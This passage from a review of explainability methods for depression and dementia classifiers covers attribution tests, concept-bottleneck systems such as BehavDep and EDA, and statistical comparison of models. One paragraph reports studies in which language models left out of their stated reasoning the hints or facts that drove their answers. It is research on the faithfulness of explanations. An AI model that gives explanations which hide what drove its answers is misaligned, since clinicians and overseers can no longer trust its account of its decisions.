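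The most detailed deletion and insertion results come from a neighbouring problem, detecting dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) compared three versions of the language model BERT on 48 test participants, half of them with dementia. One version received the transcript followed by an unfinished sentence about the patient's diagnosis, and predicted the missing word. The other two used an ordinary classification layer, and one of these also received the unfinished sentence. The researchers used integrated gradients to rank the words by how strongly they pushed the prediction towards dementia, then masked or restored the top 5%, 20% or 50%. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of dementia, in percentage points. Positive numbers are changes in the expected direction.

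| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-word model | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Missing-word model | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary classifier with the sentence | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary classifier with the sentence | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

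Restoring the words that the explanations linked to dementia made the missing-word model less likely to predict dementia. Yet this model was the most accurate of the three, at 82.9% against 80.8% for the other two, so a classifier can be accurate even when its explanations are wrong.

The ordinary classifiers pass the insertion test, but their deletion results are strange. For the classifier without the sentence, masking the top 5% of words lowered the probability by 2.6 points, while masking the top half lowered it by only 0.7. Removing more supporting words should have had a larger effect. A transcript full of gaps may resemble impaired speech, which would raise the probability again. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also warn that masking half of a transcript may produce unfamiliar inputs.

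### Attention weights and the direction of an effect

An explanation can identify an influential word but get the direction of its influence wrong. Liu and colleagues' polarity test checks for this. It removes the input with the largest attribution, positive or negative, and calculates the change in the model's confidence:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without that input)

The explanation fails if the top attribution and ΔC have different signs. A pass shows only that the top attribution has the right sign, which would happen about half the time if the signs were random.

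Liu and colleagues ran the polarity test on general tasks, such as rating reviews, classifying news and answering questions about pictures. Raw attention weights failed in 28% to 40% of cases on three datasets. In those cases, the most attended word or image region had lowered the model's confidence in its answer. Multiplying the weights by the gradient reduced the failure rate to between 2% and 6%. Integrated gradients failed in 4% of cases for one model and 23% for another. Common measures such as sufficiency hardly differed between explanations that failed the test and those that passed, so a good result on those measures does not guarantee that an explanation is right about whether a feature raised or lowered the model's confidence.

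These findings are relevant to a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, found that inputs with large attention weights don't necessarily have large effects on the prediction, and concluded that attention is not a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged the experiments the same year and argued that attention can be faithful in some cases.

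In defence of attention as an explanation for depression models, Ibrahimov and colleagues point out that a word's attention weight scales its gradient. But the gradient also depends on what the rest of the network does with the word. Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and the rest of the network multiplies it by −0.5, for an effect of −0.3. Another has a weight of 0.3 and a multiplier of 2, for an effect of +0.6. The second word has half the attention but twice the effect, in the opposite direction. This is a good reason to combine attention with gradients, as Deng and colleagues did for D-Vlog.

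The other defence is that the weights fall on sensible text. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) gives the example of a depressed user with 16 posts. The post about taking antidepressants for the first time had a weight of 0.202, compared with 0.0625 if all posts were weighted equally. The paper presents such examples as evidence that the weights are useful explanations. This example shows that the model gave weight to a post a psychiatrist would also notice, but only removing the post could show whether the prediction depended on it.

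In Tang and colleagues' model, the trained attention between words, voice and face gave every item practically the same weight. The model predicted well, but the weights did not show which items mattered. Attention can track importance in some models and not in others, so researchers need to test it each time.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A heat map might look convincing just because it traces the outline of a face. To check for this, researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and repeat the explanation. If the map hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Researchers also train a second model on the same recordings with the depression labels shuffled among people. The explanations for the two models should differ, because the second had no real connection between behaviour and depression to learn.

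These tests can reveal a bad method, but passing them is little evidence that a method works. A program that output random numbers as attributions would pass both, because its output would change every time.

Thomas and colleagues applied both tests, along with a deletion test, to networks that identify mental states, such as feeling pain or moving the tongue, from brain scans. Brain scans are further from behavioural recordings than the dementia study's data, but this study compares many methods on the same models, each retrained ten times. Plain gradients and two other gradient-based methods did well when the researchers randomised weights or labels, but poorly in the deletion test. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation showed the reverse pattern. Only a version of DeepLIFT that approximates SHAP values was among the better methods on all three tests.

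The design of the deletion test may have favoured some methods, because it removed parts of the scan by setting them to zero. Multiplying each gradient by the input gives a score of zero to any part that is already zero, and setting that part to zero changes nothing, so this method has a built-in advantage. Gradient multiplied by input did well in the test, while gradients alone did not.

Researchers can also check probing results by shuffling the labels. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used a probe to recover the dementia diagnosis from the missing-word model. The probe's macro-F1 was 0.80, but it dropped to 0.47 when they shuffled the labels. The model therefore held information about the diagnosis at the position of the missing word, even though the attributions could not trace it to particular words in the transcript.

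### Agreement between methods, folds and seeds

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared five attribution methods on a depression classifier, an unusually broad comparison for depression research. The classifier used EEG, recordings of electrical activity from 19 electrodes on the scalp, and no observable behaviour. It classified 70 patients and 70 controls with 91.4% accuracy, with no person in both the training and test data. Each method then ranked the electrodes.

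The researchers compared the electrode rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of electrode pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. There are 171 pairs for 19 electrodes.

| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | About 6 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | About 9 |
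| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | About 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 | About 48 to 55 |

Permutation swaps one electrode's signal between recordings, and DeepSHAP is the version of DeepLIFT that approximates SHAP values. Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's divergence to its different assumptions. The baseline is a plausible cause, because DeepSHAP compared each recording with 40 random training samples, while integrated gradients used artificial signals such as all zeros. The researchers also say that the integrated gradients samples came from correctly classified patients, but they don't say this about the DeepSHAP samples, so they may have applied the two methods to different recordings.

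The 0.93 agreement between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct than it appears. In this network, Grad-CAM shows which moments mattered but not which electrodes, so the researchers supplemented it with the gradient multiplied by the input. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients also multiplies the input by a gradient, averaged along a path. The electrode ranking probably came from the supplement, in which case the comparison was between two similar methods, which can agree because they share an error.

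Researchers can also test whether explanations are stable across models trained on different sets of people. In five-fold cross-validation, they train five models, each on a different four-fifths of the people. For every explanation method in the EEG study, an electrode's importance typically varied across the five models by more than half its average. The attributions to particular moments were so unstable that the researchers left them out of the main analysis. An unstable explanation might still be faithful to its own model, but it is a poor basis for a general statement about depression.

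These results don't rule out that the network relied on differences in age or medication instead of signs of depression. The men with depression in this study averaged 45 years of age and the control men 36, and the controls took no psychiatric medication, whereas many patients do. All five methods could correctly identify the electrodes the network used even if it was using them to detect age or medication.

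In the dementia study, agreement between methods was much worse. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde took the ten words that integrated gradients ranked as pushing the prediction most strongly towards dementia and the ten that pushed it most strongly away. SHAP assigned the same direction to only 11 of these 20 words, about one more than expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362, which could arise by chance with 20 words.

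Training seeds may explain some of the difference between the SHAP and integrated gradients results, because the SHAP analysis covered one trained model and the integrated gradients results averaged five. Attributions for some words varied widely across seeds. "Cookies" had an average attribution of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it may have counted towards dementia in some models and against it in others. Both methods often highlighted objects and actions in the picture that participants were describing. The filler "uh" counted against dementia on average, although earlier research associates fillers with cognitive impairment.

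### Whether people recognise the same cues

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing faithfulness, which can be tested without human judgement, from plausibility, which cannot. Papadopoulou's Delft thesis measured how closely the moments important to a model's predictions matched those chosen by people. The model classified 3.5-second segments of DAIC-WOZ interviews from action units and sound, with 86% accuracy on its training data. No test on new people ruled out the possibility that it was recognising participants.

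The explanation marked moments when the model's uncertainty changed sharply from one segment to the next. This misses some important changes, such as a jump in the predicted probability of depression from 10% to 90% between consecutive segments, because the model is equally uncertain at both values.

Seventeen lay viewers each watched six 8.5-second clips showing an animated outline of the participant's face with the original voice. They decided whether the person was depressed, picked the moment that most influenced their decision and listed the cues they noticed. Later they rewatched the clips and listed the cues at the moment that had most influenced the model's prediction. They were right in 68 of 102 viewings (66.7%), compared with about half expected from guessing, but viewers of the same clip agreed only modestly.

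The timing results do not support the claim in the thesis's abstract that people and the model give weight to similar cues when the model is right. Viewers who correctly recognised depression chose moments about two seconds before the model's, and the gap was not significantly smaller when the model had classified the segment correctly (p = 0.48). The model's importance curve did not correlate significantly with the times people chose in any clip. The claim is based on overlap between the two lists of cues. But a flat voice or a lowered brow can last for a whole 8.5-second clip, so the same viewer would probably list it at almost any moment. A comparison with randomly chosen moments would have tested this.

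*Comparative Efficacy of MultiModal AI Methods in Screening for Major Depressive Disorder* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked a model's explanations against statistical correlations instead of human judgments. The researchers filmed 89 people in Beijing completing a questionnaire, answering questions, describing images and watching videos, then used Grad-CAM to calculate an "attention score" for each measured feature. Eighteen features correlated significantly with the severity of depression. For 11 of them, the attention scores followed the same trend across the three severity groups. Frowning (AU4), for example, had a higher score in the more severely depressed groups. The researchers conclude that the model learned patterns consistent with medical knowledge, but accept that it may have overfitted.

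Part of this match could come from how Grad-CAM calculates its scores. It multiplies a weight by a feature's value, and the researchers had first shifted all the features to be positive. If patients frown more, any fixed positive weight, however small, will give frowning a higher score in patients.

The comparison also can't detect a shortcut, because a shortcut correlates with the label too. All 41 people in the depressed group were hospital patients, while 38 of the 48 in the other group were employees and students from outside. Suppose the hospital's tables were lower, so people there looked down more at the tablet that filmed them. A lowered head would then correlate with depression, the network would use it, and a faithful explanation would highlight it. A psychiatrist would find that explanation plausible, because a lowered head is a recognised sign of depression, but the classifier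 would fail in a clinic with higher tables.

Judging explanations by how well they match clinical expectations can also favour the less faithful ones. Thomas and colleagues compared each method's brain maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans. The maps that matched it best came from gradient-based methods that did poorly in the deletion test. This is probably because the statistical analysis marks every region associated with a mental state, whereas a network needs only enough of them to tell the states apart. Similarly, if a depression classifier relied on pauses alone, an explanation that added flat pitch and a quiet voice would look more complete to a clinician but be less accurate.

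A clinician's disapproval of an explanation is more informative than approval. If a map highlights something absurd, such as the headsets in Moreno and colleagues' maps, either the map or the model is flawed.

### What clinicians do with an explanation

Feng and Chaspari asked clinicians about their system, which detects depression from speech and marks the influential parts of a spectrogram. In this small pilot study, more explanations increased users' trust but also made the system more complex. The clinicians were not very familiar with AI, and the results suggest a need for more intuitive displays of speech. Greater trust is an improvement only if the prediction is right, since a convincing spectrogram could also persuade a clinician to accept a false alarm.

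Studies often measure an explanation's usefulness by asking people whether it helped them, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many examples. The review also includes a study that measured the effect of a decision-support system by how much therapists' assessments agreed. That is closer to a test of usefulness, although therapists can agree on a wrong answer.

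*Fool Me Once?* (2024) uses a stronger design, with chest X-rays. Its 85 clinical participants saw 20 cases in each of four conditions. Every case came with the AI's advice and an explanation that varied by condition. The study defines a useful explanation as one that helps the user tell whether the advice is right. Participants also reported how useful they found each explanation, so the researchers could compare participants' impressions with their decisions.

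The same design would suit depression classifiers. Clinicians would judge recordings alongside the classifier's predictions, some correct and some wrong, including some that depended on a known shortcut, such as an interviewer's follow-up question about therapy. If clinicians accepted the wrong predictions more often with an explanation than without one, the explanation would make the classifier more dangerous, even if its cues looked sensible.

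## Systems built to predict from named behaviours

Attribution methods explain a model that already exists. The alternative is to build a model whose prediction has to pass through named cues, so that the explanation is part of the calculation. This design is called a concept bottleneck. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (2026), which applies it to emotion in speech, writes it as two steps:

c = g(x), then ŷ = f(c)

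The extractor g turns the recording x into a list of named scores c, such as pause length and pitch variation. The predictor f then predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. The timing branch of Kang and colleagues' classifier works this way.

Researchers can also test such a model with an intervention, in which they change one score, keep f fixed and see whether the label changes. Changing a score is much easier than editing a video to make the person smile.

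If a program calculates "pause length" by timing the pauses, the score measures what its name suggests. Most recent systems, however, use a neural network to produce such scores, so someone has to check that they measure the behaviours they are named after.

The audio language model in *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* rates voices from 1 to 5 on named qualities, and a set of decision trees classifies the speaker from 14 features based on the ratings. On 116 people from ANDROIDS, the system reached an F1 of 0.871, compared with 0.847 for Tao and colleagues' recurrent network and 0.752 for a standard set of acoustic measures.

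The researchers compared some of the ratings with clinicians' ratings. For voice qualities such as roughness and breathiness, the average correlation was only 0.132 at first, and training on clinicians' ratings raised it to 0.519. But predicting depression from these qualities gave an F1 of only 0.782. The F1 of 0.871 came from a second list, which covers speaking behaviour such as tempo and pitch variability. The paper does not compare the ratings for that list with human judgements or measurements, though tempo and pitch range would be easy to check because software can measure them directly.

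### How extra information passes through a named score

A score can track its cue well and still carry other information, a problem called leakage. Suppose researchers train the extractor and the predictor together on depression labels, and the extractor gives a man with long pauses a score of 0.70 and a woman with identical pauses 0.71. A reader would take both scores to mean "long pauses", but a flexible predictor could use the second decimal place to tell the speaker's sex. This would help it fit the labels in DAIC-WOZ, where a larger share of women than men are labelled depressed.

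An intervention would not reveal the code. Lowering the woman's pause score from 0.71 to 0.70 might change her label, which would look like proof that pauses matter, even though her pauses were the same as the man's.

Training the extractor without depression labels removes the pressure to encode the label in a score, which is why the audio language model study did so. Its whole-number ratings can also hold less hidden information, although averaging them over a speaker's clips produces decimals again. Even with separate training, a score can still mix cues. Before the extra training, the rating that agreed best with clinicians was the overall severity of the voice problem (correlation 0.482). The researchers suspect that the model's severity ratings depended partly on how coherent the speaker's sentences were, so a rating of the voice may have contained information about the words.

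### BehavDep and the phrase "long pauses"

*From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehavDep, which names its scores after behaviours without measuring those behaviours or collecting ratings of them. A network first condenses the face and voice in each video into one list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder then converts this list into another, in which only a few entries, called factors, are active, and learns to rebuild the original list from them. Ideally, each factor would correspond to one pattern of behaviour.

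The names come from 45 phrases based on clinical literature, including "long pauses", "low eye contact" and "reduced smiling". A text encoder converts phrase k into a list of numbers tₖ. A learned projection p converts the video's factors z into a list of the same length, and the score for the phrase is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

sₖ = cos(p(z), tₖ)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. BehavDep predicts depression from a weighted average of the scores over a person's videos. Because the projection combines all the active factors, a phrase score cannot be attributed to any one of them.

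Hu and colleagues tested BehavDep on MUD3, a collection of social media videos with several from each person.

| Version | Accuracy on MUD3 |
|---|---|
| Full BehavDep | 83.3% |
| Without audio | 80.3% |
| Without video | 78.6% |
| Without concepts | 77.3% |
| Without the sparse autoencoder | 77.2% |
| Best earlier model | 78.3% |

The phrases appear to add six percentage points to accuracy, but this does not show that each score measures the behaviour its phrase names. The training data include labels for depression but none for pauses, so the projection learns to move videos towards whichever phrases help to separate the two groups. The phrases might be working only as 45 fixed reference points. Replacing them with 45 unrelated phrases, such as ones about kitchen equipment, would test this. If accuracy stayed at 83%, the improvement would not depend on the phrases' clinical meaning.

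Hu and colleagues do not report comparing the "long pauses" score with pauses measured in the recordings, and they accept that their concepts are not clinically verified indicators. Some of the concept names are also doubtful for social media videos. "Speech latency", for example, normally means the delay before someone answers a question, but people in these videos mostly talk to a camera without being asked anything.

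The main test of the explanations is an intervention on the phrase scores of someone whom BehavDep classified as depressed:

| Scores edited | Change in F1 | Label after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow speech | −0.11% | Depressed |
| Slow speech, long pauses | −0.25% | Depressed |
| Flat facial affect | −0.27% | Depressed |
| Flat facial affect, reduced facial movement | −1.84% | Not depressed |
| The four above, low eye contact | −3.35% | Not depressed |
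| Long pauses, the two facial scores, low eye contact, psychomotor retardation, emotional flattening | −4.58% | Not depressed |

The predictor clearly uses the scores, and no single edit changed the label. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model combines several kinds of behavioural evidence. But any model that adds up many scores would respond more to larger edits. The test also covers only the step from scores to label. A researcher could test the step from recording to scores by inserting silences into a recording and checking whether the "long pauses" score rises more than the "low eye contact" score.

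The paper also reports that two mental health professionals independently reviewed the evidence in an example case and found it well aligned with the person's behaviour. It gives no rating scale, agreement figure or comparison with evidence from another person. The five highest scores in that example lie between 0.494 and 0.571. Phrases such as "long pauses" and "speech latency" have similar meanings, so their lists of numbers are probably similar, and a video close to one will be close to the others whatever the person did. One of the five, "reduced speech fluency", is not on the published list of 45.

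### EDA and cues tied to moments

Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *EDA*, started from measurements instead. Their system, also called EDA, looks for nine cues, each with a published definition. The main criteria are:

| Cue | Main criterion |
|---|---|
| Little variation in loudness | Range of at most 8 decibels, and among the lowest quarter in that recording |
| Slow pitch change | Rate of change among the lowest quarter in that recording |
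| Slow articulation | Words or Chinese characters per second among the lowest quarter in that recording |
| Long pause | At least 0.5 seconds of silence within a response |
| Repeated long pauses | At least two within the same response |
| Lip corners seldom pulled down (AU15) | In at most 10% of frames, and among the lowest quarter in that recording |
| Lip corners often tightened (AU14) | In at least 20% of frames, and above the recording's 60th percentile |
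| Lowered head | At least 1.5 seconds, well below the person's average position |
| Little head movement | At least 4 seconds with about 1 degree of movement or less |

Every detection has a start time, an end time and the measurements behind it. A language model that can process sound and video then checks the clip and keeps the detection only if it finds the cue. A clinician can use the start and end times to replay the moment and disagree with the detection, which BehavDep does not allow.

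To check the cues, three researchers labelled three-second windows without seeing the system's output, and two counselling instructors joined them to vote on disputed cues. The system's annotations matched the resulting labels 91.02% of the time. This is much better evidence than BehavDep offers that the cues are named correctly, but the figure pools all nine cues and both datasets, so one cue could be much less reliable than the rest. The system and the labellers also used the same fixed windows, so the figure does not test whether the system finds the right start and end of a behaviour. Fu and colleagues note that measuring how many cues the system misses would require people to label every cue in the recordings.

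A correctly detected cue can still be weak evidence. Several definitions compare a moment with the rest of the same recording, so the slowest quarter of even a lively speaker's recording can count as slow. Half-second pauses are also common in ordinary speech. In the 772 D-Vlog recordings, the system kept 99,166 detections, or about 128 per recording, which is more than a clinician would replay.

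EDA compares a person's cues with those in labelled recordings from both groups and predicts the closer group. Separately, a language model searches the transcript for the symptoms in the nine-question PHQ. If the two results disagree, the model rereads the transcript. EDA accepts the revised answer if the model's reported confidence is above 0.8, and otherwise uses the label from the cues.

| Evidence | Accuracy, D-Vlog | Accuracy, LMVD |
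|---|---|---|
| Nine cues only | 68.91% | 69.67% |
| Transcript only | 93.52% | 81.51% |
| Both | 94.30% | 83.10% |

When asked directly for a label, the same language model achieved an F1 of 86.89% on D-Vlog and 72.58% on LMVD. EDA improved these scores by 7.61 and 9.88 percentage points, but the transcript analysis alone accounts for 6.80 and 9.29 of those points. On D-Vlog, adding the cues changed eight of the 772 labels, improving seven and worsening one. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. On LMVD, most of the small gain in accuracy came from recordings that the transcript analysis had left unclassified.

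The transcript's advantage on these datasets is unsurprising, because the students who labelled the videos relied on what the speakers said. This advantage means that the behavioural cues EDA lists are rarely the reason for its label.

Knowing when a cue occurred also did not improve classification much. On D-Vlog, EDA's cue branch reached 67.36% using only summary statistics, such as the number and total length of pauses. It reached 59.97% using only the individual timed events and 67.10% using both. On LMVD, it reached 69.28% with the statistics and 69.56% with both. These results come from a stricter version of the system that removes more detections. The time stamps are still useful for checking the evidence.

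### A lowered head in two datasets

In D-Vlog, EDA found a lowered head in 92.86% of the recordings labelled depressed and 81.97% of the others. In LMVD, the corresponding figures were 21.81% and 21.97%.

Suppose half the people in a D-Vlog sample are labelled depressed. Finding a lowered head raises the probability that a person has this label from 50% to 53%, while finding none lowers it to 28%. In LMVD, finding a lowered head leaves the probability at 50%. A report that lists "lowered head" as evidence of depression would therefore be weakly informative for D-Vlog and uninformative for LMVD, even if detection were perfect in both.

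The system itself may cause part of the contrast. The stricter version, which produced these figures, kept 76% of its initial detections across all cues in D-Vlog but only 46% in LMVD, so it may have rejected more real head movements in LMVD. The cue is also defined as a departure from the person's own average. Someone who looks down throughout a video would be the first person a clinician noticed, but has a low average and so may never trigger the cue.

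EDA deals with such differences by comparing each recording with labelled ones from the same dataset, so the cue has no fixed meaning. A clinic would therefore need its own labelled recordings before it could interpret a lowered head. Pauses would need the same comparison, because their link with depression also changed direction between datasets in Lyberatos and colleagues' study.

### Named evidence that only partly determines the label

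Some systems produce named evidence, but their predictions can also draw on other information. *DepressionAgent* has a language model describe the transcript, the voice and the face. Its opposing roles then debate these descriptions, which changes many labels. When the transcript and the behaviour supported different labels, reconsidering the evidence corrected 111 D-Vlog labels but made 59 correct ones wrong. Rereading the transcripts of people the system had judged to be at low risk corrected 35 more labels and made 10 correct ones wrong.

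As with EDA, most of the information is in the words. The transcript alone gave 89.60% accuracy, less than three percentage points below the whole system. With video alone, the system correctly identified no depressed speakers, so its descriptions of facial behaviour deserve little weight on their own.

Five psychiatrists reviewed the written evidence for 30 cases. On average, they rated it 3.65 out of 5 for relevance, 3.71 for coherence and 3.21 for clinical usefulness. They agreed very little with one another, with coefficients of 0.067 for relevance and 0.289 for coherence, where 1 would be perfect. They pointed out that the system had treated the lyrics of background music as the speaker's own words, poor sleep on an uncomfortable bed as a lasting sleep problem, and physiological tearing as distress. A reader can find such errors much more easily in a written record than in a heat map.

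Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, mark each utterance for eight kinds of content, such as hopelessness, fatigue or positive coping. Their model, PsyGAT, tracks how these change during an interview. But it also receives a representation of each sentence that has no named features, a label for the participant's personality type and, in its best version, Ellie's questions, which can act as a shortcut. The model can therefore predict depression without relying on the eight categories.

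PsyGAT's reported macro-F1 on the 35-person DAIC-WOZ development set is 89.99%, although its reported scores for the two classes, 84.96% and 93.02%, average 88.99%. Its macro-F1 on E-DAIC is 71.37%.

Vyalla and colleagues add a module, Causal-PsyGAT, that ranks nearby utterances by how likely they are to have caused a symptom to appear in the conversation. They train it after the classifier is finished, and it does not affect the prediction, so it cannot explain why someone received a label. It learns from annotations of which utterances contributed, so it models the annotators' judgements. Some of the utterances it ranks come after the symptom and could not have caused it.

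The module's scores should also be interpreted cautiously. When it considered three utterances on each side, it placed a correct utterance in its top five 99% of the time. But that gave it only six candidates, so if one were correct, five random picks would include it 83% of the time. The module ranked a correct utterance first in 46.1% of cases according to the paper's table, but 55.61% according to its text.

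### Reasons written by language models

Language models can also write a reason in ordinary prose, such as "the participant reports poor sleep and has lost interest in friends". Writing the reason before answering can improve the answer. *Dep-LLM* (2026) divides an interview into themes and has a language model reason about each one before combining the results. It scored 0.849, but only 0.702 without the division into themes and 0.711 without the step-by-step reasoning. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), however, training a model to write its reasons first made it worse at predicting dementia from medical records, although a clinical expert rated the training reasons highly for logic and accuracy.

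Neither result shows that a written reason identifies what determined the label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that explains a decision in fluent psychological language has produced a rationale, and that finding what caused the decision requires separate evidence.

EDA's public decision rule uses the language model's label only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.8. Fu and colleagues illustrate three cases in which the model reread the transcript and wrote a review. According to one review, the speaker was describing high school and not the present, and in another case the loss of interest concerned a single game. These remarks are sensible, but the model's confidence in the three cases was 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. EDA therefore took all three labels from the behavioural cues, so a clinician who read only the written reviews would have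 the wrong explanation for the labels.

An ordinary language model has no public rule to consult, so researchers change the input to see what affects its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how often an explanation mentions a fact with how much changing that fact affects the answer. For one medical question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, although these had an effect of only 0.07 on its answer. GPT-4o mentioned the patient's mental status in 10% of its explanations, although this was among the facts that most affected its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises similar experiments in which models used a hint to reach an answer and then left it out of their stated reasoning. Models trained to reason also rarely mentioned the hints.

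Studies of depression have mostly tested whether explanations are plausible. In *MLlm-DR* (2025), clinical experts fully agreed with 77% of a model's written reasons on CMDC and 64% on E-DAIC. The experts' severity ratings were slightly less accurate than the model's on E-DAIC, so their agreement is an imperfect test even of whether a reason is correct. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) compares models' explanations of social media posts with clinical reasoning, symptom by symptom. It calls the match between them "faithfulness", but a model could give the same reasons as clinicians while basing its prediction on something else.

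*EviDial* (2026) applies a more demanding test by checking, for each symptom, whether the dialogue contains evidence that supports a correct prediction. Suppose a participant reported poor appetite on the PHQ-8 but never discussed food in the conversation. A model that predicts poor appetite because the person sounds generally unhappy will be right, but any quotation it offers as evidence will be irrelevant or invented.

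Missing evidence also causes the opposite problem. In their comparison of life-history and symptom interviews, Li and colleagues instructed the model to answer "No" with the highest confidence when it found no evidence of a symptom. This discourages guessing, but a confident "no appetite problem" may mean only that nobody asked. EDA's instructions avoid this by distinguishing symptoms the speaker denied from symptoms that never came up.

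Researchers could use DAIC-WOZ to test directly whether a language model's written reasons are faithful to what drives its labels. They could give the model the transcript of interview 381 with and without Ellie's follow-up questions about therapy. If the label changed but the written reason cited poor sleep both times, the reason would have omitted the effect of those questions.

### Whether naming cues costs accuracy

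For interview transcripts, the evidence suggests that restricting a model to named cues does not make it less accurate, even though it discards information those cues don't capture. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) had a language model rate each DAIC-WOZ participant from 0 to 10 on 23 questions about symptoms, language and distorted thinking. They then used linear regression to predict the PHQ-8 score from the ratings.

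| Ratings used | Mean absolute error, 46 test participants |
|---|---|
| All 23 | 2.91 |
| Eight questions about PHQ-8 symptoms | 2.97 |
| Severity, asked for directly | 3.51 |
| Questions unrelated to depression | 5.12 |

The named ratings were more accurate than the direct estimate. This also held on 86 E-DAIC interviews, where the error was 2.86 for the named ratings and 3.87 for the direct estimate. The unrelated questions, a kind of control that BehavDep lacks, show that the content of the questions matters here.

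Lee and colleagues also checked whether each rating measured what it was named for. Seven of the eight symptom ratings correlated significantly with the participant's own answer to the matching PHQ-8 question, and three of the four language ratings correlated with word counts. The exceptions were the ratings for slowed or restless movement, which a transcript can hardly show, and for self-focused language. The ratings may still reflect a shared, general impression of distress, since those for low mood, negative tone, poor sleep and dwelling on the negative all had correlations between 0.82 and 0.89 with the model's prediction. A stricter check would test whether the sleep rating correlates more strongly with the sleep answer than with the mood answer.

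To measure what the 23 ratings of named behaviours miss, *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) added an unnamed representation of each thing the participant said. The error on DAIC-WOZ fell from 2.82 with the ratings alone to 2.47 with both inputs, though the error varied by about 0.4 between training runs. Removing the ratings from the combined model nearly doubled its error, while removing the unnamed representations had a modest effect. The error also depended on the predictor. A simple regression given both inputs had an error of 3.18, worse than with the ratings alone.

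On a much larger set of 18,450 artificial counselling sessions, by contrast, the unnamed representations alone did almost as well as the full model, and the named ratings alone did worse. DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews, too few for a network to learn which statements indicate depression, so the ratings supply that knowledge. With thousands of sessions, a network can learn this from the labels, although generated conversations may express symptoms more regularly than real ones.

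Named cues do less well for the face and voice. On the D-Vlog test set, EDA's nine cues reached 71.35% without the transcript, close to the 72.64% of STCM-Mamba, the best learned fusion model that Fu and colleagues list. On LMVD, the cues reached 69.67%, while the best learned fusion model they list, BHDD, reached 78.11%. The nine cues evidently miss something that predicts the LMVD labels. This could be behaviour that nobody has defined as a cue, or a shortcut such as video style, which a list of named behaviours is meant to exclude.

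## Why it is hard to say why one model beats another

On D-Vlog, EDA's nine cues came within about 1.3 percentage points of the best learned fusion model. The fusion model may not have detected anything the nine cues missed, because a gap of this size can come from which people were in the test set, random choices during training, or a threshold that suited the test group.

### Whether the lead is larger than chance

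Suppose two classifiers label the 47 people in the official DAIC-WOZ test set. Model A labels 38 correctly (81%) and model B 36 (77%). If the 47 are a random sample of a larger population, the margin of error on A's accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 47) ≈ 0.11

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.92. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, runs from 0.67 to 0.90. B's accuracy is well inside both intervals.

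Because both models labelled the same people, a paired test is more sensitive than a comparison of two separate intervals. One such test is McNemar's, which is based only on the people whom one model labelled correctly and the other incorrectly. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to compare two classifiers of digestive diseases.

| | Model B correct | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 33 | 5 |
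| Model A wrong | 3 | 6 |

If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being right in each of the eight disagreements. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would then occur 73% of the time (p = 0.73), so these results give no reason to prefer A.

A lead of five people can never reach the usual 0.05 level on this test, because even a 5 to 0 split of the disagreements gives p = 0.06. The smallest lead that can reach it is six people, or 13 percentage points on 47 interviews. Kang and colleagues' timing branch classified two more people correctly out of 45, and the correction for gender bias that Hu, Liu and colleagues tested classified one more correctly out of 47.

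A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equally good either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* calls models equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 3 percentage points of zero. For A and B, the interval runs from about −6 to +14 points. If A's true lead were 4.3 points and the models still disagreed on 17% of people, a study would need about 740 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, and E-DAIC has 275.

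*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) shows how to calculate the probability that the apparent winner is actually worse from the same four counts. If every combination of true rates is equally likely beforehand, that probability is about 25% for model A. Medical-imaging research, like depression research, often omits such checks. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) cites an analysis of medical-imaging papers in which most claimed a better method, few tested the claim, and many of the claims had a high probability of being due to chance.

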